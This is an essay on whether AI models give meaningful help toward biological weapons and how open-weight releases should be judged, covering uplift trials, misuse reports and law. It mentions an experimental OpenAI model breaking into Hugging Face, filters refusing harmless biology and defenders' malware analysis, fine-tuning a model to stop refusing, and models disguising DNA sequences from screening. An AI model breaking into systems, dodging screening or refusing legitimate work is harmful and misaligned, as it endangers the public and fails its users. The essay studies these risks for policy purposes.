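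The number of steps a model helps with matters too. Suppose a project has five steps and a novice has an independent 50% chance of completing each one. The chance of finishing is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If a model raises the chance at one step to 90%, the total is still below 6%, which illustrates Peppin and colleagues' point about a single link. But if it makes success 1.42 times as likely at every step, the total becomes 0.71⁵, or about 18%. Modest help could therefore greatly increase the chance of finishing, as long as it extends to every step. There was no sign of such help in the trial, which had four completions in one group and five in the other.

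All of these results describe old models. Romero-Severson and colleagues say that such studies can take months to plan and run. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory work in August 2025 and published in February 2026. Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview that April and three successors by November. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that frontier models could do.

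### Tests with experts

Developers can test a new model sooner, and their recent tests have focused on people who already know biology. A model reaches Anthropic's "CB-1" threshold if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and "CB-2" if it could substitute for the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In September 2026, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

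The system card for Mythos Preview, the safety report that accompanied the model in April, included a trial in which people wrote virology protocols. *Section 2*, an outside summary of the card, reports that protocols written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for the older Claude Opus 4.6, and that nobody produced a complete protocol. *CB Threat Models*, from the same summary, reports that the model overcomplicated its plans and could not tell workable approaches from unworkable ones well enough to replace an expert. In June, Anthropic still placed Mythos 5 below CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than before and thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

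The results for Mythos 5.2, from November, are mixed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the system card's account of teams that had 16 hours to write a report on a demanding scientific problem. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in time without the model. Yet no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated how new its ideas were. The estimates of time saved are opinions, and RAND's trial had already shown that a team can be pleased with a model's help and still produce a poor plan. The feasibility scores are better evidence because graders assigned them to finished work.

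OpenAI has reached a similar position on the lower threshold. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) treats all three models in that family as "High" capability for biological and chemical risk.

These expert trials graded documents and the laboratory trials tested novices, so no large trial has tested trained biologists doing laboratory work with a current model, which may be where models help most. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, argues that people with some university training may gain more than novices because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. If so, a trial with novices understates the danger from someone like a disgruntled graduate student. Outsiders cannot easily fill this gap because, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), governments and companies keep key evidence about biological weapons confidential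 and the law often prohibits direct testing.

### Has anyone tried to misuse a model?

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including biological misuse. Gounder's *Anthropic report* (2026) counts five biological cases, all involving scientists. Ortutay's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026) reports that in one of them, Claude's safeguards blocked a request to help write a grant application for research that would make a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous.

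Applying for a grant would be unusual for someone planning a secret weapon. Volz reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that Anthropic could not tell whether the research was legitimate, because work that leads to vaccines can also make pathogens more dangerous. The cases are good evidence that scientists use language models for risky biology and that a company can sometimes catch them, but they are no evidence that anyone was building a weapon or that Claude would have added much to what these people already knew. Anthropic also chose which cases to publish, described them as atypical, and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

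The cases fit the concern about trained users, but they don't support the usual picture of a chatbot turning an amateur into a bioterrorist. They came to light only because the scientists were using a closed model. Nobody has a similar view of what people do with downloaded weights, so the lack of known cases involving open models is weak evidence that there are none. In the report's section on conventional weapons, one group was already running a model on its own network alongside Claude.

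### Acting before proof

Anthropic and OpenAI both tightened their biological safeguards in 2025, before results from any of these trials were available. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the company released Claude Opus 4 in May under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of protections, because it could not rule out that the model would give dangerous help. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one of Anthropic's tests, in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. People using Claude without its safeguards did about 2.5 times as well as people with only basic internet resources. That is a big difference, but the groups were small and the test measured only written plans.

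OpenAI warned in June that its next models might reach the "High" level in biology. eWeek's *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Create Bioweapons* quotes the definition as "meaningful assistance to novice actors with basic relevant training." In July, OpenAI applied the safeguards for that level to ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer, while admitting that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could give novices this help.

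The reasoning was similar at both companies. A developer has to choose safeguards before release, and a laboratory trial would not finish in time. Anthropic had also argued that a capable model, unlike a website, might help in real time when a complex procedure goes wrong. SecureBio, the nonprofit behind much of the early research, extends the argument to governments in *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*. It argues that experts could watch models pass recognizable milestones in hacking, but that dangerous biological ability is harder to observe and measure and its consequences can spread by themselves, so governments that wait for a clear signal could act too late.

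The burden of precaution falls mainly on legitimate researchers. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in August 2026 Anthropic reduced the number of biology requests the model blocked by about 85%, because its filters were stopping too much harmless work. Work in areas such as virology and toxicology stayed off limits.

Skeptics' deeper objection is that the case for precaution is hard to prove wrong. If a trial finds that a model helps, that supports restrictions, but if it finds no effect, the next model might still help. Peppin and colleagues complained that much of the research was speculative and asked for precise accounts of how a model would lead to harm, with experiments to test them. Zhang and colleagues argued instead that developers and governments should have to show that models do not make dangerous biology meaningfully easier,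 or else strengthen the safeguards. It is also unclear what result would lead a developer to act. Even Mowshowitz, who agreed that Mythos 5.2 fell short of CB-2, wanted to know what higher score would have met the threshold.

Equivalence tests would answer much of this objection, provided that developers set the threshold in advance. If a company had committed to act only if a model tripled novices' success on laboratory tasks, Hong and colleagues' upper limit of 2.62 would have counted against acting on the models of mid-2025. If it had chosen a 50% increase instead, the same trial would have left the question open. Developers need more than laboratory data to choose the threshold. As the Centre for the Governance of AI explains in *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a capability test does not by itself establish the level of risk to society, which also depends on how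 many people would attempt an attack and how much harm they could do.

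## What should decide whether a model's weights are released?

A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights has to judge how much the release would add to what people can already do with other tools. This has become the standard test, used by OpenAI and a newer company, Reflection AI. The test is sensible, but a long series of releases can each pass it by adding a little, even if together they add a lot. Developers therefore also need a limit that doesn't change when a competitor releases a model.

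### What changes once the weights are public

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a license to let any foreign person use Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all its customers, as Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

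Nobody could do that to a model whose weights are public. Websites can stop offering the download, but people can keep running and sharing the copies they already have, with the safeguards removed and no monitoring by the developer.

But the same episode is also a fair argument for open weights, because everyone who relied on those two models lost them abruptly, including American customers whom the order did not concern.

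### The marginal-risk test

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out the test in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, adapting a method from computer security. It has six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Establish how large the risk already is without open models.
3. Describe the defenses that already exist, both technical and legal.
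4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk despite those defenses.
5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the added risk.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties, such as how fast models will improve.

Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven published studies of misuse and judged six of them incomplete, including the MIT hackathon. On their own, the six could not show that open models added risk, though being incomplete did not make them wrong.

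Twenty-five people wrote the paper, including staff of Meta and Hugging Face, which have a stake in open models. Even so, the test can count against openness. The team applied it to two examples and found little added risk from automated searches for software flaws, but considerable added risk from fake sexual images of real people. Such images from open models had already caused documented harm, and the team saw no good defense against them.

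The test is not enough to decide whether to release a model. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that it offers no way to weigh the added risk against the benefits of release, and that it cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of yet.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, took a similar approach in 2024. Its *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* advised the US government not to restrict weights "at this time," but to keep collecting evidence and preserve the option of restricting certain classes of model later. This was reasonable given how little the experiments of the time had found. However, a later restriction can only cover models that nobody has released yet, so the advice works only if the government notices the danger before a dangerous model is released.

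### OpenAI's worst-case version of gpt-oss

Developers of open models had usually reported how often the released version refused dangerous requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) objected that a determined attacker would modify the model. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, they trained a private copy to stop refusing and to do as well as possible on biology, with access to the web. They assumed a skilled attacker who could spend at least a million dollars on computing but could not build such a model from scratch.

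OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) examines whether an attacker could raise the model to OpenAI's "High" level of biological capability. The team gave a copy of the model extra training and compared it with a version of the closed model o3 that did not refuse, because OpenAI had already placed o3 below High. The copy beat o3 by one point on one of the company's own biology tests and did worse on the rest. The two performed about equally on outside tests from SecureBio. The copy could not match human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

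OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. On most tests, at least one of DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. On a new troubleshooting test, however, gpt-oss clearly beat all three, even without the extra training. OpenAI concluded that the release might add a little biological capability but would not substantially advance the frontier.

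Wallace and colleagues were right to test the altered model, which made their assessment much more informative than a refusal rate. Their comparison with rival models was also stricter than necessary, because they gave the special training only to their own model. They therefore probably underestimated what an attacker could get from the others and overestimated what gpt-oss would add. The main weakness is that every score came from written questions. Hong and colleagues later showed in a laboratory trial that a model that answers such questions well may still give a novice little help with laboratory work.

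### Reflection's novice trial

Reflection AI released its first open-weight model, Beam, in November 2026. The company's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates the model's biological risk as "Limited," meaning that Beam does not materially expand the threat compared with similar open-weight models. Reflection AI ran written tests on Beam and twelve other open models. Beam ranked eighth in molecular biology but first on questions about dangerous human pathogens, scoring 61%, compared with a reference score of 31% for human experts. Four other models scored within about a point of Beam on the pathogen questions.

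Reflection also ran a small trial with people. Twenty participants who had not studied science or engineering had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a known pandemic virus. Ten could use only Beam, and the other ten only Kimi K3, the Chinese open model from July. An expert then graded the plans on 14 criteria.

The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3. Nine of the ten people with Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten with Kimi K3. One person with Kimi K3 scored 56, and without that person the group's average would have been 1.1. Reflection concluded that neither model offers "material bio uplift to novice threat actors."

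The trial cannot support that conclusion. No group worked without a model, so the trial did not measure uplift. Each group also had only ten people. Nobody with Beam scored above about 4, but with a sample that small, the usual 95% limit still allows for about a quarter of similar novices scoring higher.

The score of 56 deserves more attention than an outlier normally gets, because assessing the risk of terrorism means looking for the rare person who succeeds. One person in ten with no scientific training got much further than the rest, though that participant may have been lucky or unusually good at using the model.

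Reflection acknowledges most of the trial's limits, including its size and the lack of laboratory work, and treats the trial as only one piece of evidence. A bigger gap in the assessment is that Reflection did not repeat OpenAI's worst-case training for biology. Reflection reports that Beam refused 65% of a set of high-risk biology requests, the second-best result of the thirteen models, but this is little evidence of how a retrained copy would respond.

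### When every step is small

The main objection to the marginal-risk test is that the baseline keeps rising. As an invented example, if today's open models create a risk of 100 units and each new release raises the total by 10%, the risk after five releases is 100 × 1.1⁵, or about 161 units. Yet each developer could truthfully report an increase of only 10%. After ten releases, the risk would be about 259 units.

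Something like this can already happen. OpenAI justified releasing gpt-oss partly by pointing to DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen, and a year later Reflection included gpt-oss among the models it compared with Beam. On the test about human pathogens, all thirteen models beat the expert reference score, so the developer of any one of them could have called it unremarkable by pointing to the other twelve.

Supporters of open release reasonably reply that withholding a model achieves little when equivalent weights are already public. In the invented example, withholding the fifth model would keep the risk at 146 instead of 161. If the fifth model were no better than the fourth, withholding it would not reduce the risk, and the public would lose whatever benefits it offered.

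This reply holds for a model that is equivalent to the others, but fails for the first open model to reach a new level of danger. Even then, withholding the weights may only delay attackers. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, cites a July estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking. If the gap in biology were similar, a company that published its best closed model would give attackers those capabilities roughly half a year sooner.

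Developers can keep the test and add a fixed baseline. Kapoor and colleagues explicitly allowed for comparisons with something other than the status quo, so a developer could compare each new model with the open models available on a fixed date as well as with today's. It could also set an absolute limit, as OpenAI did when it tested whether an altered gpt-oss would reach its "High" capability level. Reflection's "Limited" rating has neither a fixed baseline nor an absolute limit, because it is defined by comparison with other open models.

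### What closed weights would cost

The test leaves out the benefits of openness, which are large enough to affect the decision. The essay *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* is unusual in trying to weigh them against deaths. It estimates that publishing models that significantly help amateurs make bioweapons would cause about 100,000 more expected deaths a year than keeping such models closed and well protected. Most of these deaths come from a small added chance of a pandemic like Covid.

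The estimate is very rough, as the author says. An extra 0.1% chance per year of a pandemic that kills 30 million people gives 30,000 expected deaths a year. To reach 100,000, the probability would have to be about three times as high or the disease deadlier. Nobody knows how many competent people would attempt such an attack.

The author still thinks such a release would probably do more good than harm. Researchers outside the companies need weights to study a model's inner workings and to retrain it freely, and the author expects this research to reduce the bigger danger of later AI systems escaping human control. This conclusion depends heavily on the author's estimate of a roughly 30% chance of an AI takeover. Anyone who thinks that danger is small, or that companies and governments would handle it well, should draw the opposite conclusion from the same death toll. The author also calls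 the benefit uncertain and declines to campaign for such releases.

One reader replied that safety researchers had barely used the largest open models and mostly worked with small ones. If so, developers could provide much of the benefit to safety research by publishing small models and keeping the most capable ones closed. Companies could also give outside researchers better access to closed models, which the author agrees would weaken the case for open weights.

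The other major benefit of openness is that it spreads power. People with a model's weights can decide for themselves how to use it, instead of being limited to what its developer allows. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hall interviews Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist who questions letting a few companies control the most powerful systems. But Kapoor and colleagues thought open weights were unlikely to reduce the dominance of the few firms that supply chips and computing power.

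Hall also describes a case in which dependence on closed models hindered defense. After an experimental OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, Hugging Face tried to investigate with commercial American models. Those models refused to analyze some of the malicious code, so the company used a Chinese open-weight model instead. Biologists face the same problem when a filter misclassifies vaccine research as weapons work.

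### What the law requires

American policy currently treats open models more lightly than closed ones. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a framework for testing advanced models before release. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the version officials showed companies in August is voluntary, covers only closed models, and states that nothing in it restricts open models after release. Mitchell (2026) reported that officials were considering adding open models.

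This exemption leaves out the Chinese models that worry Washington most, as Fortune (2026) pointed out. It may not please even the developers it spares, because some people in the industry fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. Congress has not settled the matter. In December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, according to Dille (2026) in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*.

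The European Union bases its strictest duties on a model's capability and reach, not on whether its weights are public. Developers of open-source models can skip some of the AI Act's requirements if they don't charge for the model and they publish its weights, architecture and instructions for use, as CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* explains. The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk," the law's category for models that could cause harm on a large scale. Their developers must notify the Commission and take steps to keep the model safe and secure, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026, although developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

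The European approach is close to what an article in Tech Policy Press recommended for the United States. The article called a ban on open models a terrible idea but said there was no reason to exempt them from duties to reduce risk. That position seems right for biology, where the danger depends on what a model can do and how easily people can misuse it.

But no single government can control the supply of open models. Hall cites a Mozilla report that seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese and open-weight in August 2026. Stoica argues that restricting American developers would not stop malicious people from getting similar models elsewhere. An August article in Just Security adds that shutting down American open models would push the rest of the world towards Chinese ones.

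Export controls also cannot reach copies that people already have, though they can apply to a company that hosts a model, as Anthropic found in June. According to another Just Security article, applying these controls to open weights would force developers to check who their users are, which defeats the purpose of open release, and would do little about domestic misuse.

### Which controls would help?

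Controls on DNA synthesis work whichever model an attacker uses. Companies that make DNA to order can check both the requested sequence and the customer, which requires no limits on weights. According to the essay on open-weight releases, much stricter screening could remove most of the risk while models only help amateurs make known weapons, but not once models can help design new ones. Stricter screening would cause some delay and expense for DNA companies and legitimate laboratories.

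Screening will also need to improve as models do. Reflection tested whether models could disguise dangerous sequences from screening software. Kimi K3 had the highest average score, 46%, compared with 28% for Beam. Nobody ordered any DNA, so these scores do not show that real companies would have missed the disguised sequences.

Filtering dangerous biology out of the training data is attractive for open models because the protection is part of the weights, but there is little evidence that it works. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of some biological data in gpt-oss's training, and the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which had no such reduction. Removing half of the material is a mild intervention, so stricter filtering might still help.

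The essay guesses that filtering the training data could cut the risk to a half or a third, even though a determined attacker could train the model on the missing material. Filtering would also make the model worse at legitimate virology. Reflection removed personal information and sexual content from Beam's training data but has left filters for specific dangers to future models.

Staged release gives selected partners access before the public, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues for intermediate options like this over a purely open or closed choice. A delay lets outsiders find problems while the developer can still cancel the public release, but somebody has to choose the partners, and researchers without connections may have to wait. Releasing the weights to the public is still irreversible. Delay also helps less in biology than in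 software, where fixes arrive much faster.

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes giving AI companies the antitrust exemption they want so that they can cooperate on security. In exchange, they would have to release capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, but only after each one passes an independent risk evaluation. This would make it harder for a company to use safety as an excuse for never releasing open models, although the result would depend on how strict the evaluators were.

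Withholding weights above a capability threshold is the only one of these options that keeps a dangerous model's safeguards in its developer's hands. It also has the largest downside, because outside researchers and smaller companies lose the model entirely. It makes most sense for a developer whose model, once altered, would exceed both the threshold and every open model already available. If a Chinese competitor publishes an equivalent six months later, withholding will have gained six months, which might be enough time for DNA companies to upgrade their screening but probably not for anyone to develop and distribute a vaccine.
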